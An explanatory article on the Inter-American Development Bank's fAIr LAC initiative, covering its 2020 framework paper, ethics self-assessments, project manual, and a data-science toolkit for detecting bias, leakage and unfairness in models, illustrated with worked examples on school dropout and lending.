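# fAIr LAC's tools and guides for responsible AI under Marcelo Cabrol

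## What is fAIr LAC, and what did it publish while Marcelo Cabrol ran the Social Sector?

fAIr LAC is an initiative of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) Group for the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Latin America and the Caribbean, the region behind the last three letters of its name. The bank launched it in 2019 and relaunched it in November 2023 as fAIr LAC+, according to the Jamaica Observer's *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC* (2023). It supports pilot projects and publishes questionnaires, manuals and code for people who commission or build AI systems, above all in public services.

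The IDB, founded in 1959 and based in Washington, lends to governments in the region and advises them on policy. Two parts of the group produced the early tools. The Social Sector department works with governments on education, employment, social protection and health, and it wrote its publications for ministries. IDB Lab, the group's innovation laboratory, provides money, knowledge and contacts to new ventures that may help vulnerable people, and it wrote for start-ups.

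Marcelo Cabrol managed the Social Sector from August 2017 until about October 2021. According to Concordia's short biography, *Marcelo Cabrol*, he is Argentine and joined the bank in 1998 as a project specialist, headed its education division from 2007 to 2012 and then ran external relations. He took part in fAIr LAC as a head of department and co-wrote its framework paper. Cristina Pombo coordinated the initiative, according to the acknowledgements in *Uso responsável da IA para as políticas públicas* (González, Ortiz and Sánchez Ávalos, 2020).

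The founding project bears the number RG-T3450. Early Warning System's *Fair LAC*, an entry in a database of development-bank projects, dates it to 24 April 2019 and puts its cost at US$0.53 million. It was a technical cooperation, meaning advisory work rather than a loan. Its stated aim was to help the IDB, and first of all its Social Sector, gain the analytical and practical skills to promote ethical and widespread use of AI in social services. The budget could support some studies and guides but little work on building systems for ministries. A second project, RG-T3638, covered the design and execution of pilots. The IDB designed the initiative with C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology and public policy, and a group of regional experts. *Ethical artificial intelligence starting point and not aspiration*, by Carrasco, Rosales and Turiso, dates the initiative's start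 to late 2019, some months after the date of the founding project.

### The framework paper of January 2020

*fAIr LAC* (2020), a technical note by Pombo, Cabrol, Natalia González Alarcón and Roberto Sánchez Ávalos, explains why a development bank should concern itself with AI. The IDB's catalogue dates the English edition to 30 January 2020.

*Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, the Spanish edition of the paper by Cabrol, González and colleagues, begins by noting that the region had made real progress against poverty but remained the most unequal in the world. AI might help narrow the gap by making social services better and easier to reach, for example by adapting lessons to each pupil's progress or matching job-seekers with vacancies and training. The same software can also widen the gap, and the paper warns against a society in which the poor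 get mass-produced technology and only the rich get personal attention.

Cabrol and colleagues also make an economic argument, citing an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could add a percentage point to the region's annual growth by 2035. Like any such forecast, it should be treated with caution, but little in the paper depends on it. Their account of government capacity matters more. Drawing on a 2019 index of governments' readiness for AI, they find that the region lacked a coherent policy approach, had too few people in government who understood the technology, and had not yet connected public and private money with the technical expertise it had. Mexico, Colombia, Uruguay and Argentina were only then drawing up policies and strategies.

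The paper's central claim is that an AI project should begin with a social problem, not with the technology. For some problems, AI will be of little use or the wrong tool. The authors use the writer Evgeny Morozov's phrase "technological solutionism" for the belief that technology can solve social problems without suitable policies alongside it. They propose to counter this belief with an analysis of necessity and proportionality each time someone considers using AI, weighing the risk to people's rights, the number of people the system could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. A system can pass this test and work as designed but still do harm if the policy response attached to it is wrong.

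From working sessions with specialists in the region the authors drew up eight groups of challenges:

- digital transformation and technical capacity, including fragmented records and scarce data on poor rural areas
- understanding the problem and framing the policy
- infrastructure and security
- flaws already present in the data
- technical errors in developing the model
- use of the results in real decisions
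- accountability, including privacy and legal liability
- systemic effects on jobs, on competition and on the way people work with machines

Some of these challenges concern data security. In 2016, human error left Mexico's electoral roll, with data on about 94 million people, on a storage service without a password. Cabrol and colleagues acknowledge that such leaks are not specific to AI, but argue that the spread of AI in digital services exposes more personal data to them. Other challenges are specific to systems that learn from examples. The paper cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial face-recognition services trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces. The error rate was 0.8% for white men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

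The paper's most useful distinction is between an unfair output and an unequal outcome. An output is unfair when the system makes systematic errors against a group. An outcome can be unequal even without such errors, because using the system puts a disproportionate burden on people who are already marginalised. The paper's example is software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Even if the software satisfies a chosen mathematical definition of fairness, its effects can accumulate on certain groups and keep them marginalised. A technical check on the model therefore cannot show whether a policy is fair, and what counts as fair may differ between countries or between uses of the same system.

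To meet these challenges, the bank planned three lines of work. The first was a network, with an expert advisory group and a public register of AI projects in the region's social services. The second was building capacity through pilot projects, incentives and practical guides. The third was quality control, which ranged from voluntary guidelines through certifiable standards to binding law. The authors wanted an ethics self-assessment that any company could use. They acknowledged that self-regulation is weak because a company's incentives may conflict with the general welfare, but defended it as a first step that was quick to introduce and easy to revise. Official standards and rules would have to accompany it. Local hubs were to adapt this work to national conditions, and by December 2019 there were three, in Uruguay, Costa Rica and the Mexican state of Jalisco.

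### The practical publications

The framework paper sets out a programme and leaves the detail to later documents. Cabrol did not co-write any of the three main tools that followed.

*Ethical Assessment of AI for Actors within the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem* (Rosales Torres, Buenadicha Sánchez and Narita, 2021) is the application guide to IDB Lab's ethics self-assessment, a questionnaire that entrepreneurs use to examine the ethical risks of their own product. *Responsible use of AI for public policy* (Hermosilla, González Alarcón, Pombo, Sánchez Ávalos and two colleagues, 2021) is the manual for planning and then overseeing an AI project. The data-science toolkit, by Sánchez Ávalos, Felipe González and Teresa Ortiz, shows technical teams how to find and reduce errors in a model. The bank made it jointly with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental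 body that sets policy standards.

| Issued | Publication | Authors | Issued by | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2020 | Framework paper | Cabrol and colleagues | Social Sector | Governments, companies, civil society |
| 2020 or 2021 | Data-science toolkit | González and colleagues | IDB, under the Social Sector's founding project, with the OECD | Technical teams |
| 18 May 2021 | Guide to the ethics self-assessment for entrepreneurs | Rosales Torres and colleagues | IDB Lab | Start-ups |
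| 22 September 2021 | Project manual | Hermosilla and colleagues | Social Sector | Officials who plan and run AI projects |

The toolkit is hard to date. Its Portuguese edition carries a 2020 copyright, and *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an OECD paper, also cites it as a work of 2020. But the Portuguese text refers to OECD guidance on data ethics from 2021, so that edition must have been finished in 2021 or later. A first version in 2020 and a later revision would explain both facts. The IDB's catalogue lists the project manual as issued on 22 September 2021, a few weeks before Cabrol left the department, and available in the catalogue from 8 June 2022.

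fAIr LAC also lists several smaller guides among its tools. *El ABC de la interoperabilidad de los servicios sociales*, which Pombo and four co-authors published in 2019, sets out a framework for connecting the separate digital systems of social services so that authorised staff can find complete and accurate records. *Gestión ética de los datos* is about the ethical management of data. *Aprendizaje en línea seguro* is a guide for schools on protecting data in online learning. The list gives no dates for the last two, nor for a self-assessment aimed at the public sector, so it does not establish whether they belong to Cabrol's years.

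*Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*, Aránguiz Villagrán's guide to algorithmic audits (checks of a system against set standards), probably followed the project manual, since it has a higher catalogue number. IDB Lab later issued *fAIr Venture*, a risk template for investors, under the fAIr LAC+ name, and *fAIr Tech Radar* (2025), a study of how mature and how responsible AI technologies are, in November 2025.

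### From principles to practice

fAIr LAC did not write its own code of ethics. It adopted the AI Principles that the OECD's member countries agreed in May 2019, the first international standard on AI that governments signed. The G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. When the framework paper appeared, six countries of the region had signed up: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru.

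Five of the principles concern values, and the data-science toolkit draws on them directly:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, which includes reducing inequality.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: those who build and run AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide safeguards that allow people to intervene.
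3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should learn enough about the reasons for a result to contest it.
4. Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly throughout its life, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and its operators should keep records that let them trace how it reached a result.
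5. Accountability: the organisations and people who develop, deploy or operate a system answer for its proper functioning.

These principles are general enough that few officials would object to them, but that also makes them hard to apply. OECD's *Responsible use of AI for public policy*, the English page for the toolkit, acknowledges that the many existing sets of principles offer only high-level guidance and "very little clarity on the best practices for putting those principles into operation". For example, if a ministry wants a model to help award school scholarships, the second principle requires fairness but doesn't specify whether girls and boys should receive awards at the same rate or whether equally qualified pupils should have the same chance. Where qualifications differ between the groups, these two rules can pick different children. The principle also gives programmers no method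 to test for either.

The tools deal with this by turning principles into questions, forms and tests. However, González and colleagues state that they do not mean to regulate or explain what a decision-maker's goals should be. A team can follow every technical recommendation in the service of a bad policy, and it has to catch this earlier, using the project manual and the self-assessments.

### Two kinds of system and four stages

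The harm a faulty prediction can do depends partly on how it is used. In a decision-support system, a person uses the software's prediction to make a decision. In a decision-making system, the output becomes the decision without direct human intervention. For example, a school authority might use a model to estimate which pupils are likely to drop out. The model supports a decision if a counsellor uses the list to choose which families to call, but the software makes the decision if it automatically enrols pupils in a programme or removes them from one.

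Cabrol and colleagues suggest that AI might serve only as one input among others, given its limitations in high-risk situations. The evidence they cite shows that this is not a complete safeguard, because human review does not remove bias and may also lose whatever value the prediction had. Research by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that some public servants ignored the software's results, while others combined them with professional knowledge and common sense that had its own biases.

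The manuals follow a system of either kind through the four stages of the AI lifecycle. In conception and design, the decision-maker defines the problem, the action that will follow from a prediction, and the groups that need protection. In data collection and processing, the team checks whether its records are accurate and cover the people to whom the system will apply. In model development and validation, the team trains the model on past cases and tests it on cases not used in training. The last stage is use and monitoring. Monitoring is needed because a model that was accurate in one year may become less accurate as the world changes. Teams often go back and forth between stages, and accountability applies to all four.

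González and colleagues place this cycle of AI development third among five steps of public policy. It comes after officials identify a social problem and formulate an intervention, and before they carry out the policy and evaluate it. In the dropout example, the authority would need to know what it can offer a pupil at risk, and have some evidence that the offer works, before anyone trains a model.

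## What do the self-assessments and the project manual ask before a system is built?

Many governments in the region wanted more practical help than principles could give. The OECD's *Efforts to develop a responsible, trustworthy and human-centric approach* reports that in a 2020 survey of digital government agencies, seven of the 11 countries that replied said a lack of guidance on the ethical use of data was a strong or moderate barrier to their work. Some of the seven had already signed the OECD AI Principles or written principles of their own.

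fAIr LAC offers three tools for the period before anyone writes code: an ethics self-assessment for the public sector, another for entrepreneurs, and the project manual. None of them requires programming.

### The public-sector self-assessment

fAIr LAC describes the public-sector version as a questionnaire to identify red flags in the aspects of an AI project that matter most for reducing ethical risk. A team can use it to evaluate a system's ethical performance from the beginning, according to fAIr LAC's *Uso responsable de IA para política pública*, a page on the initiative's website. The questionnaire probably dates from mid-2020 at the earliest. *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that lists fAIr LAC's pilots as of May 2020, describes the self-assessments as still in development.

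Smart Dubai, the city's digital government office, has a questionnaire with the same purpose, the *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*, which turns the answers into a score. The user first describes the system and classes its decisions as non-significant, significant or critical. The guidelines that apply depend on this classification. The user then rates the system against guidelines on fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, and notes any steps the team has taken to reduce the risks. The guidelines that the office recommends most strongly carry more weight in the score. Smart Dubai treats a score above 70% as decent and one below 50% as a sign that the team has more to do. It also warns that a score of 100% means only that the system meets a minimum set of guidelines, not that it is fully ethical.

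A single score can also hide a serious problem. A benefits system with excellent documentation could score well even if it wrongly turns away rural applicants. Reporting each red flag separately avoids this, but officials still have to decide which flags should stop a project.

### IDB Lab's guide for entrepreneurs

Rosales Torres and colleagues divide their guide for entrepreneurs into six dimensions. The questions below illustrate each dimension for an imaginary start-up whose software scores shopkeepers who apply for small loans. They are not the guide's own wording.

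1. Conceptualisation and design: do shopkeepers need a faster decision on their loans, and could a simpler method provide it?
2. Governance and security: who in the company can see customers' payment records, and what will it do if they leak?
3. Human involvement in AI systems: can an employee overturn a refusal, and does that employee have the time and information to do so?
4. AI lifecycle, which here means data and algorithms: do the past loan records include enough women and rural customers for their scores to be accurate?
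5. Relevant actors: whom does the score affect apart from the lender and the borrower?
6. Communications: does a rejected applicant learn that software produced the score, and how to challenge it?

The guide's questions come in three levels, from ventures that are still an idea to mature companies that already develop innovative products. The split makes sense because a founder with no customers can only explain how the company will obtain its data, while an established lender can check the loan applications it has refused. Rosales Torres and colleagues also recommend the guide to companies that manage data without using AI.

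The online version is called fAIr LAC 3S, after a framework of three parts: Solution, System and Society. IDB Lab began to develop it with entrepreneurs in 2020, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence as a Starting Point and Not as an Aspiration* (Carrasco, Rosales and Turiso, 2023). Judging by their names, the parts seem to cover first the product, then the data and software behind it, and then the people affected by the results. The loan software could suit the shopkeepers who use it and still use old records that underrate women. If many lenders bought the same score, one error could shut a person out of all of them, and the company would not find that harm by studying its own product alone.

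According to fAIr LAC, a company completes the online assessment over about two weeks with help from IDB Lab staff and mentors. The two sides first agree on the scope and sign a participation agreement with a confidentiality clause. The company then answers the questions and receives a profile of its "ethical balance", a diagnosis and recommendations. Next it gets training on how to act on the recommendations, and finally a diploma with publicity material. According to fAIr LAC's *Entrepreneurial Journey*, a company can also use the results to draw up a roadmap and compare itself with others in its industry.

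fAIr LAC also encourages companies to put a slide on ethical AI in their presentations to investors. This gives a busy founder a reason to take part, but it carries a risk too. fAIr LAC awards its badge for participation, and an investor who sees it might take it as proof that the product is safe.

### The project manual

The 96-page project manual by Hermosilla and colleagues starts at an earlier stage than the self-assessments, with the policy problem. María Paz Hermosilla directs GobLab, the public innovation laboratory of Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, according to the website Índice Latam. According to fAIr LAC, the manual comes with a checklist, a template for a feasibility workshop, a worksheet and recommendations for the project director.

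fAIr LAC's *Project Design and Feasibility Sheet* shows the method best. The Center for Data Science and Public Policy at the University of Chicago wrote the original version, and GobLab later updated it with Carnegie Mellon University and the Instituto Tecnológico de Monterrey. The sheet has ten parts, and the first two only record the names of the project and the organisation.

In this invented example, a regional education authority has 50,000 secondary pupils, and 4,000 of them leave school early each year. Its counsellors can visit 1,000 families a year, and an official wonders whether AI could help choose which families to visit.

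The official writes down what the problem is, whom it affects and how badly, why it is a priority for the institution, and whether anyone has used AI on something similar. "We have no model to predict dropout" would be a poor answer because it describes a missing tool, not a social problem. The authority also needs to know which of its own pupils leave, and from which schools, so regional statistics would not be enough. *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, for example, puts the share of students aged 18 to 24 who dropped out before finishing secondary school at more than 22%.

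**Feasibility.** Next, the official considers whether the authority has the power, money and staff to act, and whether it needs other agencies. If many pupils leave because their families need their wages, counsellors can do little without the ministry that pays family benefits. The official must also judge whether the available data are good enough to change how the authority currently responds. There is little reason to continue the project if the data only confirm what head teachers already know.

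**Objectives.** Each objective needs a measure and a list of limitations, such as budget, law or political will. The authority might aim to reduce the number of early leavers from 4,000 to 3,500 within two years. The worksheet states that a predictive model is not itself an objective, so an accurate model that kept nobody in school would have failed. It also notes that objectives can compete. If a rural visit takes twice as long as one in town, counsellors can make two fewer visits in town for each rural family they see.

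**Actions.** The official then lists what the institution does or could do about the problem, who does it, for whom, how often and through which channel. The worksheet's example is a workshop on responsible sexuality for 13-year-olds, which school psychologists might run once a year. In the dropout project, counsellors might choose each month which families to visit, while the authority awards transport grants once a year. These details determine what kind of prediction is useful, because a counsellor who has to choose families in April can't use a list of names that arrives in December.

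**Data.** For each data source inside the institution, the team records its contents, its level of detail, how often staff update it, who is in charge of it and how they store it. The team also notes whether the records carry a reliable identifier, such as a national identity number, that links them to other sources. Attendance records might be unusable if schools keep them on paper or send them in only at the end of the year. The team answers similar questions about outside sources and notes whether it needs a legal agreement to use them.

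The team may also name data it would ideally like to have. The worksheet's suggestions include phone records, camera footage and DNA, which are strange examples for a guide to responsible use. More intimate data might improve a prediction, but an official would need a far stronger reason to collect them.

**Analysis.** The team waits until the eighth part to choose a technique, such as description, prediction or detection, and to say which action the analysis will inform and how to validate it. The worksheet lists historical data and a randomised trial as possible ways to do so. In the dropout case, the team could use past records to check whether the model picks out pupils who later left, and a trial that randomly assigned visits among pupils on the list to find out whether a visit keeps them in school, which is what the authority wants to know.

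**Ethics and law.** The ninth part has five headings. The answers in the last column continue the illustration.

| Heading | What the team has to answer | Possible answer for the dropout project |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Is AI the right way to solve the problem, what are the alternatives, and what harm could the project do? | A call to every family after ten days of absence might find most of the same pupils. Teachers may expect less of a pupil on the list. |
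| Social licence, meaning public acceptance | Would the people affected approve? What is the legal basis for using the data, and do people need a way to see, correct or delete them? | Parents may accept the use of attendance records but object to the use of health records. |
| Transparency | Who should know about the project, how can they contact the institution, and does anyone need an explanation of the analysis? | Parents and teachers should know. Counsellors need to see why a pupil is on the list. |
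| Discrimination and equity | What inequalities exist already, which groups need protection, and what biases might the data have? | Rural schools report absences late, so the model may miss their pupils. |
| Accountability | Who provides information, who is responsible for errors, and what monitoring and training are in place? | The head of pupil welfare is responsible for errors and reviews the results every term. |

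In the last part, on the team, the official names the people the project needs, including those who hold the data and run the computers, those who deal with the problem now, and specialists in data analysis, law and communications.

The direct question of whether AI is the right tool comes near the end of the worksheet, after the team has mapped its data and chosen its analysis. By then the team has done a good deal of work and may be reluctant to accept that counting ten days of absence and making a phone call would do. Officials would do well to answer that question first, in keeping with the necessity and proportionality test that Cabrol and colleagues proposed.

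### Execution and monitoring

The project director remains responsible for what happens to the plan in a completed worksheet. fAIr LAC's *Lista de verificación para el director del proyecto* (2022), an annex to the manual, sets out the director's tasks throughout the AI lifecycle. The first tasks are largely political. The director has to talk to the staff who currently handle the problem, contact institutions that have tried AI on a similar one, and secure a commitment from the organisation's leadership.

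While the technical team prepares the data, the director explains how the institution collected them and what the variables mean. The director also makes some choices that look technical, such as whether to fill in missing values with estimates or drop a variable, and has to record what the project gains and loses by each choice. In its recommendations for managers, fAIr LAC (2022) adds that the director should tell the technical team which groups to treat as protected and help to find out why values are missing. For example, if a flood closed several schools for a month, someone in the authority will know about it, but a programmer might see only blank cells or mistake them for full attendance.

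The director also chooses the model, using criteria that include equity as well as efficiency and effectiveness. The institution must have the people and money to run the model, so a slightly less accurate one that the authority's own staff can maintain may be the better choice. If the data or the model turn out worse than expected, the director adjusts the plan, and after the data stage this can include redefining the problem.

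Once the system is in use, the checklist gives the director several lasting duties:

- train the staff who work with the system, and write a manual for them
- give them a way to report problems
- set up a simple procedure to correct errors that affect people
- monitor the model automatically, or at least at regular intervals
- keep a secure record of its results
- set aside money for maintenance
- report regularly, in plain language, on the system's effects
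- answer individuals who ask about their own results

In the dropout project, a mother might learn that her son is on the list because his school recorded a hospital stay as truancy. She should be able to get the error corrected without a lawyer. Money for maintenance matters just as much, because a project that spends its whole budget on development will have nobody to notice when the predictions get worse.

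At every stage, the director also confirms that the technical team has completed its own list, fAIr LAC's *Robust and Responsible AI Checklist* (2022). The team is meant to review this list continuously with the decision-maker.

### Can a team assess its own work?

All three tools rely on people to judge their own projects, and nothing compels them to answer truthfully. A start-up that wants a good profile can exaggerate the quality of its data, and an official under pressure to launch a system can tick every box. Smart Dubai states that nobody will check the answers to its questionnaire. fAIr LAC's online version for entrepreneurs is somewhat stricter because mentors take part, but they have only two weeks, so they presumably have to rely on what the company shows them.

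Honest mistakes in the answers may be a bigger problem than lies. Teams use the worksheet to list the biases they think their data might have, so they will leave out any they haven't thought of. For example, officials in the capital may not know that a village school fills in its attendance register once a week from memory. The questions on social licence have the same weakness, because officials have to say whether the people affected would approve of the project but can answer without speaking to any of them.

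There is still a good case for asking these questions. They take little effort to answer, and they come when a team can still easily change or drop its plans. Many harms begin with something nobody considered, and a careful team that has to name the person responsible for errors will at least notice if there isn't one. Written answers also leave a record that an auditor or a successor can later compare with what happened. The OECD survey suggests that the alternative for many ministries was little or no guidance, rather than a strict inspection.

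There is some evidence that the method finds real faults. IDB Lab reports in *From Building AI to Controlling It* that work with its tools in finance, employment and health identified discrimination in credit scoring, poor data governance and a lack of transparency. These findings became roadmaps for improvement, but IDB Lab gives no figures for how many companies carried theirs out.

Rosales Torres and colleagues address the problem of self-marking by involving funders and accelerators in self-regulation, as well as entrepreneurs. They count this among their guide's main innovations. Accelerators are programmes that train young companies and introduce them to investors. An investor can refuse to fund a company that gives bad answers. Before investing in the loan software, for example, a fund could ask for approval rates for men and women and hold back part of the money until the company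 explained any gap. Carrasco and colleagues report that IDB Lab built the 3S method into its own checks before financing a project. IDB Lab later helped to create fAIr Venture so that other investors could do something similar.

This answer is a real improvement but an incomplete one, because a funder's interests only partly overlap with the public's. IDB Lab exists partly to help vulnerable people, but an ordinary fund makes money when its companies grow, and a lender that wrongly rejects rural shopkeepers may grow well without them. The fund has a financial reason to object mainly when the fault could lead to a lawsuit, a scandal or lost sales. The fund also has the most influence before it invests, while a model can get worse years later. Companies that fund themselves from revenue don't face this pressure, and the confidentiality agreement that protects a start-up's secrets may also keep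 the findings from the people its software rejects.

The answer is even weaker for the public sector, because a ministry that pays for its own system has no investor to satisfy. Under the project manual, the closest thing to an outside check is that the director confirms the technical team's checklist, but the director and the team work on the same project and may be equally keen to see it launched. The audit guide by Aránguiz Villagrán came out only in April 2022.

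## How does the data-science toolkit find errors and unfairness in a model?

The director of an AI project can confirm that the technical team has filled in its checklist, but the team needs to know how to carry out the checks. González and colleagues wrote the data-science toolkit to explain how. They assume basic knowledge of statistics and programming, and for each stage of the AI lifecycle they describe common errors and how to detect and reduce them. They don't teach any particular modelling technique, because the same errors occur in simple and complex models.

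An error is the difference between a prediction and the true value. Random errors are noise, while errors that consistently go in one direction, or affect one group, are bias. The toolkit's example is a scale that always adds a kilo. The average of ten weighings would still be a kilo too high, and making a biased dataset larger doesn't remove its bias either.

### Who decides and who tests

González and colleagues divide the work between the policymaker and the technical team. The policymaker knows the social problem, so they choose the intervention, the population it serves, the protected groups and the fairness criterion. The technical team explains what is feasible and what could go wrong, and tests whether the predictions meet the chosen criterion. In the dropout project, the education authority would decide whether rural pupils need protection and what equal treatment means for them,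 and the programmers would then measure whether the model treats them that way.

This division is sensible, since programmers have no mandate to decide who gets a scarce public benefit. But it is hard to keep to, because few officials can choose between mathematical definitions of fairness without seeing how each would affect actual applicants, and only the technical team can show them. The toolkit therefore recommends that the two sides confer after the data stage, after modelling and during monitoring.

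### The three forms

The checklist follows the AI lifecycle and marks each item as qualitative or quantitative. It draws on two earlier lists, A. Fritzler's *An Ethical Checklist for Data Science* (2015) and DrivenData's *An Ethics Checklist for Data Scientists* (2019), which the IDB cites in its online edition. The full toolkit includes a question about whether the team has a plan for responding to anyone harmed by the results, but fAIr LAC's separate English checklist omits it.

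The data profile adapts *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The IDB's *Perfil de datos*, a Spanish version with boxes to fill in, has four parts:

- source: who created the dataset, why and by what method
- governance: who owns the data, and whether they identify individuals
- structure: how often the data change, and which version the team is using
- quality: how well the data cover places, periods and protected groups, and why any values are missing

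The question about the original purpose is especially useful. For example, a school that keeps attendance records to justify its funding has a reason to count absent pupils as present.

The model profile comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. The team fills it in as the project advances, covering the model's purpose, training data, algorithm, errors, fairness results and monitoring plan. It also has a space for uses the team did not consider. If the education authority later wanted to use its dropout list to award scholarships, it should see from this entry that it must retest the model first. Standard model cards would also let potential users compare models before choosing one, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

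### Errors in the data

Historical records can contain patterns that a policymaker does not want to repeat. González and colleagues cite a recruitment system that Amazon tried in 2015. The company trained it on ten years of hiring decisions in a male-dominated industry, and the system recommended men more often.

Proxy variables cause a subtler problem. To identify patients who would need more care, American hospitals used a system that treated past spending as a proxy for need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that even when the system predicted spending accurately, it underestimated the needs of Black patients, because less money had been spent on their treatment than on equally sick white patients.

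The toolkit's workbook, a set of worked examples in the programming language R, includes a similar case about stocks of medicine. A model predicts a pharmacy's weekly sales with an average error of only 4%. But in weeks when stock runs out, sales are lower than demand. A manager who orders 5% more than the predicted sales makes the shortages worse. Dropping the weeks with shortages from the data doesn't solve the problem either, because the remaining weeks tend to be those with low demand.

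Unrepresentative samples can do as much damage. In a random sample, each household has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can estimate how far a result may be from the true figure for the whole population. Phone records, social media and administrative files don't provide a basis for that estimate. A social media sample with equal numbers of men and women can still be unrepresentative, because its users may be younger and better educated than the population.

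González and colleagues demonstrate the danger with Mexico's 2014 household income and spending survey. They estimate a household's income from details such as the number of light bulbs, the number of people working, whether there is a car or a washing machine, and the education of the household head. They train one model only on households with a mobile phone in the least deprived areas, to imitate a phone survey that reached nobody else. For comparison, they train the same model on a sample of equal size from the whole survey.

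The phone-survey model has an average error of 0.37, on a logarithmic scale, for households like those in its training data, and 0.42 for households from the whole survey. Much of the increase comes from poorer households. For those with less than 10,000 pesos a month, the model overstates income by 41.2%, while the model trained on the representative sample overstates it by 15.2%. Some overstatement is normal because models tend to predict values too close to the average for extreme cases.

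Suppose a ministry used these estimates to give a benefit to households earning less than 10,000 pesos a month. If the estimates overstated income by 41.2%, a family earning 8,000 pesos would appear to earn about 11,300 and would get nothing. If the overstatement were 15.2%, the family would appear to earn about 9,200 and would qualify. The ministry might not notice that it had wrongly excluded families, because its records would show them earning too much to qualify.

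Imperfect data may be all a team has, so the toolkit does not tell teams to discard it. It recommends that they at least validate the model on a sample that supports conclusions about the whole target population and is large enough to cover the protected groups. If no such sample exists, it recommends that people who know how the data was produced analyse the risks.

Missing values can also mislead a team. People with high incomes, for example, often decline to state them in surveys, so filling the gaps with the average would make the rich look poorer than they are. If a team fills gaps, González and colleagues prefer doing it several times with different plausible values, to see how much the results depend on the guesses.

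### Errors in building and testing the model

A model can do well on its training data by memorising them. The team therefore sets aside validation data to compare models, and preferably also test data that it leaves untouched until it has chosen one. A large gap between training and validation results is a sign of overfitting, where the model has learned chance patterns in the training data. A model that is too simple may also make systematic errors for particular groups.

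These checks only work if no information leaks from the validation data into training. In one example, González and colleagues generate random data and pick the variables that best match the outcome before splitting the data. The model appears to be 73% accurate, but its accuracy falls to 49% on new data. Splitting the data before selecting variables, rescaling them or balancing groups prevents this leak.

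Another kind of leakage comes from information that will not be available when the system makes its prediction. In one of the workbook's examples, a model appears to predict accurately which credit card applications a company will accept. One of its variables is card spending, which includes spending on the card the person is applying for. Rejected applicants have spent nothing on that card, so the variable partly reveals the company's decision. Without that variable, the model predicts that every application in the test data will be accepted, and it is right 74.5% of the time only because the company accepted most applications. Delays in recording data can cause the same problem. If the police register some thefts weeks late, a model trained on complete records will have to make predictions from incomplete ones.

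The next choice is the cut-off, the probability above which the system treats a case as positive. Many programs use 0.5 by default, and the toolkit advises against accepting that without thought. Its example is a file of 5,822 insurance customers, of whom only 6% bought a caravan policy. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model identifies none of the 43 buyers in the test data, yet it classifies 92% of the customers correctly because almost nobody buys. The same model is useful with a cut-off of about 0.04, when it finds 74% of the buyers, although it also wrongly picks out 45% of the other customers.

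Whether 0.04 is a good cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An unwanted leaflet does little harm, while a missed case of a deadly disease may lead to a death. In another example, an institution can spend 5,000 pesos per student on support that reduces the probability of dropping out by 60%. González and colleagues simulate the gains at different cut-offs and suggest one between 0.2 and 0.3. They also compare the result with giving the same support to students at random, which separates the value of the model from the value of the support.

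Some faults do not show up in any of the measures the team has chosen. For example, a search system might score well and still favour advertisements. The toolkit therefore also recommends that a panel of experts and users judge whether individual predictions are reasonable.

### Which kind of fairness?

González and colleagues reject removing the protected attribute from the data as a way to avoid discrimination, because other variables, such as a postcode, may carry much the same information. Removing the attribute can also make a model worse for the people this is meant to protect, for instance if their risk of high blood pressure differs from that of other groups.

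They describe several criteria that a team can test instead. In the formulas below, A is the group, Y is what really happens (1 if the person repays a loan) and D is the decision (1 if the lender accepts).

- Demographic parity: the lender accepts the same share of each group, so P(D = 1 | A) is the same for every A.
- Equalised odds: the false-positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A), and the false-negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A), are each the same for every group. Here a false positive is a loan to someone who will not repay, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would.
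- Equal opportunity: the lender accepts the same share of those who would repay in each group, so P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) is the same for every A. This is the half of equalised odds that concerns false negatives.
- Counterfactual fairness: the decision about a person would stay the same if that person's protected attribute were different.

The workbook compares the first and third criteria on simulated loans, using an example adapted from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. The simulation has 10,000 blue applicants and 2,000 orange ones, who represent a disadvantaged minority with lower average credit scores. González and colleagues write that the two groups have equal repayment rates, but their results show rates of 49.5% for blue and 30.0% for orange. The rates are equal only for blue and orange applicants with the same score.

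At first the lender accepts everyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above 0.6. It accepts 33.0% of the blue group and 7.4% of the orange group. This gap alone does not prove unfairness, since fewer orange applicants would repay. But among applicants who would repay, the lender accepts 48.5% of the blue group and only 16.8% of the orange group.

| Rule | Blue applicants accepted, of those who would repay | Orange applicants accepted, of those who would repay |
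|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 0.6 | 48.5% | 16.8% |
| Demographic parity, with 45% of each group accepted | 62.6% | 68.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 65.0% | 65.2% |

For demographic parity, the lender needs a cut-off of 0.521 for blue applicants and 0.297 for orange ones. Reliable blue applicants then do slightly worse than reliable orange ones. The lender also accepts about 900 orange applicants, of whom only 410 would repay and the rest would default. The workbook doesn't discuss this drawback, but a default may be worse for a poor family than a refusal.

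The workbook finally applies the equal opportunity criterion. In each group, the lender ranks the people who would repay and sets the cut-off to reject the lowest 35% of them. This makes the two groups' acceptance rates nearly equal, but the workbook does not check whether the false-positive rates match, so it does not show that the result satisfies equalised odds.

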